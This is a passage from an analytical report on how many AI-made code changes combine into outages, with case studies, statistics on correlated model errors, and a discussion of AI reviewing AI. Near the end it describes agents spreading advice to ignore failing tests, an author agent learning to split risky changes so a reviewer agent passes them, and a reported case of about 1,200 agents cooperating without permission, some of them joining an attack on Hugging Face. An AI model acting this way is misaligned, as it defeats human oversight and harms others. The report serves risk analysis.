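The studies' different settings can explain some of this disagreement. If AI's drafts contain more errors than people's, the number that reach users will depend on how many errors reviews and tests catch. A company with strict reviews and thorough automated tests would then see more failed builds but no extra reverts, while an open-source project that merges agents' work after a quick look would see more fixes afterwards. This explanation fits the studies of C++ and of open source, as well as DORA's view that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses a team already has. It does not fit Faros's finding that strong engineering practices gave no protection, and we would need better incident data to settle the matter.

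The studies also differ in whether they compare changes or teams. If AI produces so many pull requests that a company's tired reviewers start to miss errors in everybody's work, both AI-written and human-written changes will fail more often. A study that compares the two within that company may find no difference, but one that compares the whole team before and after it adopted AI would detect the harm. Faros's and DORA's team-level results are worth taking seriously despite their weaker methods, partly because the harm that matters for cumulative risk may occur in changes that AI didn't write.

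### Failures per change and failures in total

In an example from DORA's calculator, a company goes from 50 deployments a year to 56 as its change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failed deployments increase by about a third, from 2.5 a year to 3.36. The higher failure rate alone would have raised them to 3.0, and the extra deployments alone to 2.8. Assuming four hours of downtime per failure at $100,000 an hour, DORA puts the added cost at $344,000 a year. The inputs are invented, but few teams would notice a change from 5% to 6% in a single quarter.

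At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times theirs. Reverts per pull request therefore fell by about a fifth, but they would have had to fall by 44% to keep the number of reverts per developer from rising.

None of the favourable results comes near the improvement needed to offset such growth. A company can reasonably conclude from them that individual AI-written changes are not unusually dangerous, but not that the number of incidents will stay the same.

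### Two disputed outages at Amazon

If an agent deletes a production database, there is little doubt about the cause. Most cases are less clear, and two disputes between Amazon and the Financial Times show how much blaming AI for an incident depends on what counts as a cause.

In December 2025 a disruption affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, what they are spending. The Financial Times later attributed the disruption to AI and reported that a second incident had also affected AWS. Amazon called the claim about a second incident "entirely false" and blamed the December disruption on user error. It said someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and argued that this could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. It also stressed that the disruption affected only one service in one of its 39 regions.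 It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

These explanations are compatible. Excessive permissions do no harm until a person or program uses them. If an AI tool took the damaging action, the permissions allowed it to, but the tool's behaviour was also a cause. Amazon's reply covers only the permissions, not the action that interrupted the service.

The second dispute concerned a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site and app in March 2026. The Financial Times suggested that AI-written code had caused several of them. Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims.

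Amazon acknowledged that AI played a part in one of the outages. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still says the cause was unrelated to AI, and blames a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far. That is hard to accept in full, because the outdated wiki, the tool's wrong advice, the engineer's trust in it, and the systems' failure to contain the mistake all contributed. Any study that sorts changes by who wrote the code would count this as a human failure, because a person made the change.

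Amazon probably holds much of the evidence that would settle these cases, because it has a formal process for investigating incidents, called Correction of Error. An outsider would need a timeline of every command that altered the live system, showing whether a person or an agent issued it and with what permissions. The agent's instructions and its record of actions would show whether it did what someone had asked. Engineers could then repeat the task on a copy of the system, using a person or an ordinary script instead of the agent, to see whether the same damage followed.

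Even a complete account of both episodes would not show how often changes made with AI fail. A company that makes a very large number of changes with AI will have some incidents involving AI, even if the average change is very safe. Comparing the failure rates of changes made with and without AI would require Amazon to publish how many of each it made over the same period, how many of each led to incidents, and how large and difficult the changes were.

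## How do harmless-looking changes combine to cause an outage?

In many large outages, something that has worked for months fails because of a change elsewhere in the system. Both are harmless on their own, so there is no single bad change to find. People who argue over whether AI caused an outage, as Amazon and the Financial Times did, usually look for one anyway.

Five postmortems from four companies, covering failures between October 2025 and November 2026, describe in detail how harmless-looking changes combine to cause an outage. None shows AI causing a failure. Three concern ordinary software and automation, Microsoft ruled out AI in a fourth, and the fifth, about Claude Code, leaves open whether a person or a model wrote the faulty changes. The cases still matter for autonomous changes because none of the mechanisms depends on who makes a change, and each has more chances to occur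 when there are more changes.

### A latent defect meets an ordinary day

For almost 24 hours from 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Their requests normally pass through a large group of gateway servers, which Microsoft had updated in July to fix an earlier problem. According to Microsoft's preliminary account, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the company rolled out the update worldwide over several weeks, and it then ran for more than three months without trouble.

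The update contained a latent defect in how the servers used a lock, which lets one task at a time use a shared piece of data while the others wait. Under heavy load, waiting tasks piled up until a server ran out of processor time and memory. The pile-up is worse on machines with more processor cores, because more tasks compete for the lock at once. Microsoft's load tests were therefore less likely to expose the defect because they had used older, weaker machines, which engineers would normally expect to be a harsher test.

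Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version of 20 November, names three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, Teams traffic had shifted onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have disrupted the service without the defect.

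The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated problem the day before, but the final report attributes it to maintenance. Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by about 16%, which a healthy system should absorb easily.

When the first servers stopped responding, the network sent their traffic to the others, which then hit the same defect. This rerouting is a standard safety measure, but here it spread the failure. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had failed. If the rest had received all the traffic, each would have carried at least five times its usual load. Boundaries between regional groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate fault let it through. The update was also too old for Microsoft's usual rollback tools to remove quickly (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames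 its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

On 13 November, before it had finished its review, Microsoft said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*). That statement is weaker evidence than a finding from the completed review would be.

A team that makes more changes will probably have more defects like this one in its system at any given time. Their number is roughly the rate at which changes add them multiplied by the average time each one stays. Suppose 1% of changes leave a latent defect, and each lasts ten months before someone finds it or something triggers it. A team making 100 changes a month then has about ten of them at any time. At 1,000 changes a month it has about 100, and every maintenance window or traffic peak has ten times as many chances to trigger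 one.

### Two automated programs get in each other's way

Many of Amazon's cloud services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numeric addresses of machines that can answer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which software keeps up to date. One program, the DNS Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Another, the DNS Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate locations so that the work continues if one fails.

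The software contained a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, the timing went wrong:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
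3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old. One of those was now the live plan, so every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, and engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore them by hand. AWS then switched off both programs worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

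Each action was sensible by itself, whether applying a plan that had just passed an age check or deleting plans that should not have been in use. To find the problem, a tester would have had to delay one Enactor until its plan was many generations old, while another finished its work at the right moment.

An AI agent has the same gap between check and action when it reads the state of a system, works for ten minutes and then acts on what it read. A common remedy is to make each write conditional, so that the database accepts a new value only if the current value is still the one the writer last read. This stops one writer from unknowingly overwriting another's change to the same value. It would not have protected the shop from its longer timeout and extra retries, because those agents edited different values.

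### Valid settings meet two versions of the software

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that passes traffic between internet users and its customers' websites. It failed on 29 October 2025, and the disruption lasted from 15:45 to 00:05 UTC the next day, according to Microsoft's customer notice *MO1181369* (2025). Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer websites became very slow (InfoQ, 2025).

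*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes the service's two halves. The control plane accepts customers' settings, such as which server should handle which requests, and translates them into internal data. In the data plane, servers at more than 200 sites load that data and handle the traffic. Microsoft takes two or three weeks to roll out a new version of the software, so the old and new versions run side by side for part of that time.

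On 29 October, two versions of the control plane processed a sequence of customers' settings changes and produced data that the data plane could not handle safely. The fault was in how the control plane translated the changes, and customers could not have known that the order of their edits mattered.

Microsoft sent the data out in stages and checked the servers' health at each one. Every check passed because the crash came later. A server would load the new settings, report success, and only then clear the old settings from memory in the background. To do this safely, it kept a count of which settings were still in use, and a latent defect in the counting crashed the server's main process. By then the data had reached every site, and the system had saved it as the "last known good" version, the copy used for automatic rollback. Restarting a server's main process meant reloading hundreds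 of thousands of settings, which took about four and a half hours.

Three weeks earlier, the same staged process had correctly blocked another batch of incompatible data. Engineers then bypassed the process while cleaning up by hand, which set off a smaller outage, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft has since removed the bypass. Servers now finish all their work on new settings before they report success, so faults appear within ten seconds. Microsoft has also been extending its tests to cover sequences that cross versions.

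Those tests get harder as releases become more frequent. If each rollout takes 15 days and a team releases a new version every 15 days, two versions are live at once, so there is one pair to test. If the team releases every three days, about six versions are live, and there are 15 pairs to test. A gradual rollout limits the harm from a bad version, but it also means that different versions run alongside each other for longer.

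### A permissions change alters a file

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions and shows how a change can do harm far from where it was made. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request to a customer's website comes from a person or a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The traits the model examines, called features, come in a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network because attackers change tactics quickly.

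A database query builds the file by listing the columns of a table with a particular name. Cloudflare's database holds two sets of tables with the same names, one for people and programs to query and another underneath that stores the data. The query did not specify which set to use. This had caused no problems because the account that ran the query could see only the first set.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare deployed a change to control access more precisely, which let accounts see the underlying tables as well. The query then began returning columns from both sets of tables. The program that loaded the file had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use, and it crashed when the list grew past 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200.

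Nobody had been obviously careless. The permissions change improved security, and the limit on features stopped the program from using too much memory. To predict the outage, a reviewer of the permissions change would have had to know that a query elsewhere in the company depended on the old permissions.

Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, which made the fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part, so the network kept recovering and failing again every few minutes. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. They did not stop the bad files until 14:24, nearly three hours after the first errors. The gradual rollout had limited how many database machines changed, but a single updated machine could produce a bad file that went to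 the whole network.

### Three changes look like one decline

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a less dramatic failure, in which the product kept running but got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect (2026) | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent work |
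| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

At most two of these three overlapped, and for less than two weeks, so interaction between them can't explain most of the harm. They were hard to tell apart because each affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Early reports were also hard to distinguish from the complaints any product receives.

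The second change was meant to save computation when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. It should have cleared the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic did not catch the bug in several human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, or its own daily use. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version queued messages, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. It believes the same bug also led to a seemingly unrelated complaint, that customers were reaching their usage limits sooner.

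When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its own AI reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug as long as it could also read the other codebases involved, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated review, though by then engineers already knew which pull requests to examine.

The third change did involve a combination, since Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality together with other prompt changes. Engineers found the harm by removing lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, using a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. This method can miss some combinations. If either of two lines is enough to cause the harm, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem harmless.

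Some of the best evidence of the overall decline came from outside Anthropic, in Stella Laurenzo's published audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (the commands and file operations that the agent performs). InfoQ (2026) reports that Laurenzo found the agent had shifted from studying code before editing it towards editing sooner, and notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit. An audit of total behaviour can reveal a decline even when nobody knows how many changes caused it, but those changes still have to be identified.

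### Two changes pass their tests and fail together

Some bad combinations already exist in the code before anyone deploys it, as in this small example from the shop:

```python
# shipping.py, in the main copy
def shipping_cost(order):
    return 5        # dollars

# Change A: edits shipping.py and everything that uses it
def shipping_cost(order):
    return 500      # cents

# Change B: adds a new file, gifts.py
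def gift_total(order):
    return order.price + shipping_cost(order)

def test_gift_total():
    assert gift_total(Order(price=20)) == 25
```

Change A converts the shipping cost from dollars to cents and updates all the code that uses it. The gift feature does not exist yet. Change B adds it, starting from the same main copy, where shipping is still 5, and its test confirms that a $20 gift costs $25 in total. Each change passes its tests, and Git merges them without a conflict because they edit different files. The shop then charges $520 for the gift because the gift code treats the 500 cents for shipping as dollars.

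A merge queue, such as the one Uber uses, prevents this by testing each approved pull request on top of the ones ahead of it. With A first in line, the queue tests the main copy with A, and then with both A and B. The second run fails because the gift total is 520 instead of the 25 the test requires. The queue merges A and sends B back to its author. To save time, many queues start both runs at once, without waiting for A to pass. If A fails, the queue throws away the combined build and tests B again without A, which is one reason Uber's queue abandons so many builds.

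If B's test had used a stand-in that always returns 5 instead of the real shipping function, it would have passed with or without change A, and the queue would have merged both changes with the same fault. The queue would also merge the shop's longer timeout and extra retries, because no test runs them against a slow payment service. A queue usually covers only one codebase, while permissions, settings and customers' data reach the live system by other routes.

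A merge queue probably would not have stopped any of the five failures. Microsoft's defect appeared only under heavy traffic on large machines, the AWS race required a rare delay, and the Azure and Cloudflare outages began with changes that were not code. Anthropic's tests passed on the code as it would run. A queue is still worth having, because agents that work in parallel will often write pairs like A and B, which are easy to catch before they merge.

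### Overload that continues after its trigger has gone

A system can stay overloaded after the trigger that overloaded it is gone, because the overload creates enough extra work to keep itself going. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Nathan Bronson and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure.

Retries are a common source of that extra work. Suppose the shop's payment service can handle 300 attempts a second, and on a busy evening customers make 140 payments a second. For ten seconds, a network fault makes every attempt time out. With one retry allowed, each payment produces two attempts, or 280 a second. The service can handle that rate, so it slowly clears its backlog after the network recovers.

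The checkout allows three retries, so each payment can produce up to four attempts, for a total of up to 560 a second. The backlog grows, every attempt waits past its timeout, and the checkout tries again. The network is fine by now, but the service spends all its time on attempts that the checkout has already abandoned. The service will not recover until someone cuts the traffic or enough customers stop trying to pay.

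More generally, if the service can handle *C* attempts a second and the checkout makes up to *r* retries, the service can get stuck whenever customers make more than *C*/(1 + *r*) payments a second. This assumes that an abandoned attempt takes as much work as any other. By raising the retry limit from one to three, the agent halved this threshold from 150 payments a second to 75. No dashboard would show the lower threshold on a normal evening, when almost every payment succeeds at the first attempt.

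In the AWS outage, DynamoDB's addresses were back by 2:25 in the morning, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, still could not start new ones. A management program has to hold a lease, a claim that expires unless the program renews it, on every physical server it uses. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the program tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for recovering from this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". At 4:14 engineers began to limit incoming work and restart machines to empty the queues, and by 5:28 the leases were back, three hours after the original fault had ended.

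Microsoft's outage only partly fits this pattern. Constantin reports that waiting traffic overwhelmed the gateway servers each time they came back, and the failure continued long after the American traffic peak. But one of the original causes, the July defect, was still present. Cloudflare had a mild version of the problem. After engineers fixed the main fault, a backlog of login attempts, increased by retries, slowed the customer dashboard until they added capacity.

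Lexiang Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and nearly half had more than one trigger. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. The sample depends on what companies chose to publish, so it is better evidence that these failures are a regular part of large outages than of how common they are overall.

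### How many conditions does a failure need?

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that failures usually require far fewer than ten conditions to coincide, so testing combinations can be practical. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined reports of faults in several kinds of software and counted how many inputs or settings had to take particular values at once for each fault to cause a failure.

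| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% |

None of the failures studied needed more than six conditions to combine, so testing takes much less work than it first appears to. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but 13 well-chosen tests cover every combination of any three settings.

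Microsoft's outage looks typical by this standard because it involved three operating conditions, though the count depends on how one describes them. Maintenance, Teams traffic and the daily peak all raised the load on each server, so a tester could have replaced them with a single condition, a very busy server. The other condition that mattered was a machine with many cores. A tester could easily have combined heavy load with many cores if anyone had known to include the number of cores in the test.

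The NIST results apply less well to the other cases. The researchers counted conditions within one program, while Cloudflare's failure started with a database's permissions and spread to a program on a different set of machines. The AWS and Azure failures also depended on the order and timing of events, which a list of settings does not capture. The small numbers are therefore reassuring mainly for combinations that a team can list in advance.

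### Testing accident theory against the cases

Accident researchers described failures like these long before cloud computing. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts affect each other in ways their designers did not foresee (interactive complexity) and where one event follows another so quickly that people have no time to step in (tight coupling).

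The AWS outage fits Perrow's account well. Few people could have predicted that a slow Enactor would overlap with a faster one's clean-up, and the addresses disappeared as soon as that happened. Perrow also warned that safety features add interactions of their own. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and the race would not have happened with only one. At Microsoft, the rerouting that normally protects users from a broken server spread the failure to healthy ones.

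The Claude Code case fits Perrow's theory badly, because Anthropic had weeks to act. These postmortems also can't establish his claim that such accidents are inevitable. Most of the immediate repairs were ordinary, such as naming the database in the query, checking the plan's age again before writing, and running load tests on bigger machines. Perrow could answer that each repair removes one interaction and leaves thousands. Todd La Porte and other researchers on "high-reliability organisations" pointed instead to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and fast but have few serious accidents. These five outages can't settle that argument, because they include no systems that avoided failure.

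Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain several faults, that they normally run partly broken, and that a disaster needs several small failures to coincide. Microsoft's gateways had been running with a hidden defect and missing servers, and users noticed neither until traffic rose. Cook also thought it was a mistake to name a single root cause. AWS names one, the race condition, but its outage also needed an unusual delay, a clean-up at the wrong moment and software that could not repair the result.

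Cook's account fits the cases very closely, but this may be partly a selection effect. Large companies have defences that stop most simple mistakes, and they publish long postmortems mainly for failures that got through all of them. They rarely publish them for smaller outages with one plain cause, so the public record probably overstates how often an outage requires a combination of faults.

*Drift into Failure* (2011), by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, comes closest to the idea of cumulative risk. It describes organisations that approach disaster through small steps, each a reasonable departure from the one before. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw mechanism in its tail wore out for lack of grease. The airline greased the mechanism every 700 flight hours in 1985, but a series of extensions had raised the interval to about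 2,550 hours by 1996. Each extension was modest compared with the previous interval, but together they more than tripled it.

In four of the five postmortems, those from Microsoft, AWS, Azure and Cloudflare, the defects had no effect until something triggered them. They did not worsen step by step, so these cases are not drift. Claude Code is a partial exception, because all three changes were attempts to save time or computing that put some quality at risk, which is the kind of steady pressure Dekker describes. The slow growth in processor and memory use that Tran and colleagues measured in AI-written C++ is a better candidate for drift, although it has not yet led to a publicly known outage.

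Drift may also be more common than postmortems suggest, because their timelines tend to start with the trigger. Cloudflare's timeline starts at 11:05 on the day of the outage, 23 minutes before the first errors, and omits when someone wrote the query.

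## Can separate changes share a hidden link?

Most of the changes behind the five outages were unconnected until they interacted on the live system. Other changes are linked from the start, for instance because the same model wrote them or their authors relied on the same document. Someone who reviews one change at a time is unlikely to notice such a link.

The table orders the possible links by how much intent they need, with the shop's agents as examples.

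| Link | Example | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Two agents happen to change the timeout and the retry limit in the same week | Bound to happen with enough changes |
| Shared error | Ten agents make the same mistake because they run the same model or read the same outdated page | Strong, from many experiments |
| Influence | One agent follows bad advice that another left in a comment | Plausible, but hardly measured |
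| Joint pattern | An author agent and a reviewer agent adapt to each other until risky changes pass easily | Mostly argument |
| Deliberate coordination | Several agents pursue one goal, and each makes part of the change | Observed during a test |

### The same average, with much worse days

If 100 agents each make a harmful error on 1% of days, there is one error a day on average. If the errors are independent, four or more will fall on the same day about seven times a year, so a cluster of that size is no reason to suspect a hidden link. Ten or more independent errors would fall on the same day only about once in 36,000 years, because the chance on any given day is roughly one in ten million.

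If the errors are fully shared, all 100 agents err together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year, and none errs on any other day. The average is still one error a day, so the yearly total would look the same.

Even if agents share only a small fraction of their errors, days with many errors become much more common. Suppose all 100 agents err together on one day in 1,000, and each also errs independently on slightly under 1% of days, so the average stays at one error a day. Only a tenth of the errors are shared, but a day with ten or more errors comes about every three years.

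Engineers call several failures a common-cause failure when they look separate but share one cause. Such failures are dangerous because teams plan for ordinary days. A team with enough engineers to repair one or two faults a day can't repair 100, and backups help little if they fail for the same reason as the systems they back up.

### Programs written apart that fail together

N-version programming is meant to make critical software reliable through independence. Separate teams each write their own version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only one input in a million.

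Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs.

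Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The common faults the researchers analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so shared classes can't explain them. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision.

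Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual errors more easily than common ones. If so, errors that get past a company's checks are more likely to be shared than errors in the code as first written.

The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and the researchers did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the technique still objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work.

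Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined 23 models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, and this mistake appeared across different agents and languages.

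Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of all the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which two better ones can outvote. Voting can't remove an error that most of the group shares. At the 95th percentile, where only 5% of programs or groups did worse, voting barely reduced failures, from 429 to 419.

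### How often language models make the same mistake

Even models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mainly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. Some of this difference is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

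*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors that models from three companies made in forecasting real events, and found an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. As a rough comparison, correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Asking more models adds less information than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which model to trust.

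The best measurements for code come from Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt style had almost no effect, so giving copies of one model different instructions probably does little to make their errors independent.

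It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them. Nogueira and colleagues found that on programming problems, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, though repeated attempts by the same model still failed in similar ways. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which allow only a few wrong answers, and this may partly explain the disagreement. Neither study included today's leading models.

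A team can choose models that differ from each other, but the benefit is modest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) estimates how differently 38 models construct their answers by measuring how well their texts compress together. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou warn that the number of companies or model families in a group is a poor guide to whether its members will fail together.

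### When an AI reviews an AI's work

Shared errors matter most when one AI writes a change and another approves it. Suppose an author agent makes a harmful error in 20 of every 1,000 changes, and each reviewer agent independently catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. In the right-hand column below, five of the 20 errors come from a misconception all the models share, so no reviewer catches them.

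| Reviewer agents | Errors missed per 1,000 changes, nothing shared | Errors missed per 1,000 changes, five shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6.5 |
| Two | 0.2 | 5.15 |
| Three | 0.02 | 5.02 |

A team with three reviewers that assumes they make mistakes independently would expect to miss one error in 50,000 changes. It would actually miss about 250 times as many, and a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would hardly help.

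Tests on real pairs of models show that a reviewer's ability matters as well as its independence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 as author and reviewer on 116 programming problems. The reviewer, which could read the code but not run it, then produced a final version.

| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
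|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 |

Shared blind spots do not seem to be all that matters. If they were, each model would fix more of the other's failures than of its own. Codex fixed no more of Claude's failures than Claude did, although Claude had only ten, too few for a precise comparison. Codex also broke many more working programs than Claude did. It repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, though some of those repairs may have been luck, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds.

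Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from mixing models. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. The model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors in two separate reviews. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from a different company, found 56.7%. However, this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have just been the better reviewer.

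Song's study was small, and the surviving records of the same-model reviews are incomplete. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own, where a blind spot shared by author and reviewer would do the most harm. A team that tests its reviewer agent only on planted errors could therefore overestimate how well it catches the model's own mistakes.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that a model family may overlook the same security weaknesses it tends to write. To reduce missed defects, it proposes requiring several agents, potentially based on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. The experiments suggest this would help, but much less than the number of reviewers implies.

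A second model also can't help much if both models rely on the same wrong document, like the outdated wiki behind one of Amazon's outages. Suppose the shop's wiki still describes the payment service as ignoring duplicate requests, which it stopped doing last year. Agents working on checkout, refunds and subscriptions each rely on the wiki and add retries. The reviewer agent, which runs a different model, checks the wiki and approves all three changes. The payment service then processes some payments twice in three parts of the shop at once.

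A test against the real payment service would reveal this mistake whichever model ran it. Bhati therefore recommends several kinds of evidence for high-risk changes, such as automated code analysis, tests by both people and agents, and a canary release. Two checks are more independent when they use different information, even if the same model runs both.

### Agents that influence each other

Agents can also affect each other through the code, comments and notes they leave. A coding agent reads the surrounding code and comments before making a change, and some agents keep notes, often called memory, that later sessions can use. An agent that can't get a payment test to pass might leave a comment saying that failures of this test are safe to ignore. The next agent might read the comment, ignore a real failure and repeat the advice in its own notes.

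Bad advice in a code comment can spread when agents copy it. If every copy leads to one more each week, a single comment becomes 1,024 copies in ten weeks. The advice dies out if the team corrects copies faster than agents make them. Using different models may not stop the spread, because they all read the same comments. There seems to be no public measurement of how often this happens on production systems.

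Agents might also settle into a joint pattern without being told to. Suppose an author agent keeps notes on which of its pull requests were approved and learns that small ones pass more easily, so it begins to split risky changes into harmless-looking pieces. Meanwhile, the team keeps adjusting the reviewer agent to raise fewer false alarms, so the reviewer objects less often. After a few months almost everything passes, although nobody intended this and neither agent did anything that looks like collusion. This could happen only if the agents' behaviour adapts to past results, through memory or further training.

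This is still an argument rather than an observation about production changes, and some evidence suggests that agents coordinate badly. Bhati describes CooperBench, a set of more than 600 collaborative coding tasks, in which agents were about 30% less successful working together than when one agent did both parts. They communicated poorly, departed from what they had agreed and misjudged what their partners would do. Agents like these would probably get in each other's way more often than work towards a common end. But the author and reviewer above don't need to be good at cooperating, because the feedback from each approval is enough.

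### Deliberate coordination

AI agents have coordinated deliberately at least once. Greenblatt (2026), a contributor to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without permission during a test in July 2026, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those agents were not maintaining a production system, so the incident is only weak evidence about whether agents would pursue a shared aim through months of ordinary-looking changes.

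The best precedent for that is human. xz Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of Linux include it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how somebody using the name Jia Tan gained control of it from Lasse Collin, an unpaid volunteer who maintained it:

1. In October 2021 Tan sent the project a small, harmless change. More followed, and they seem fine even in retrospect.
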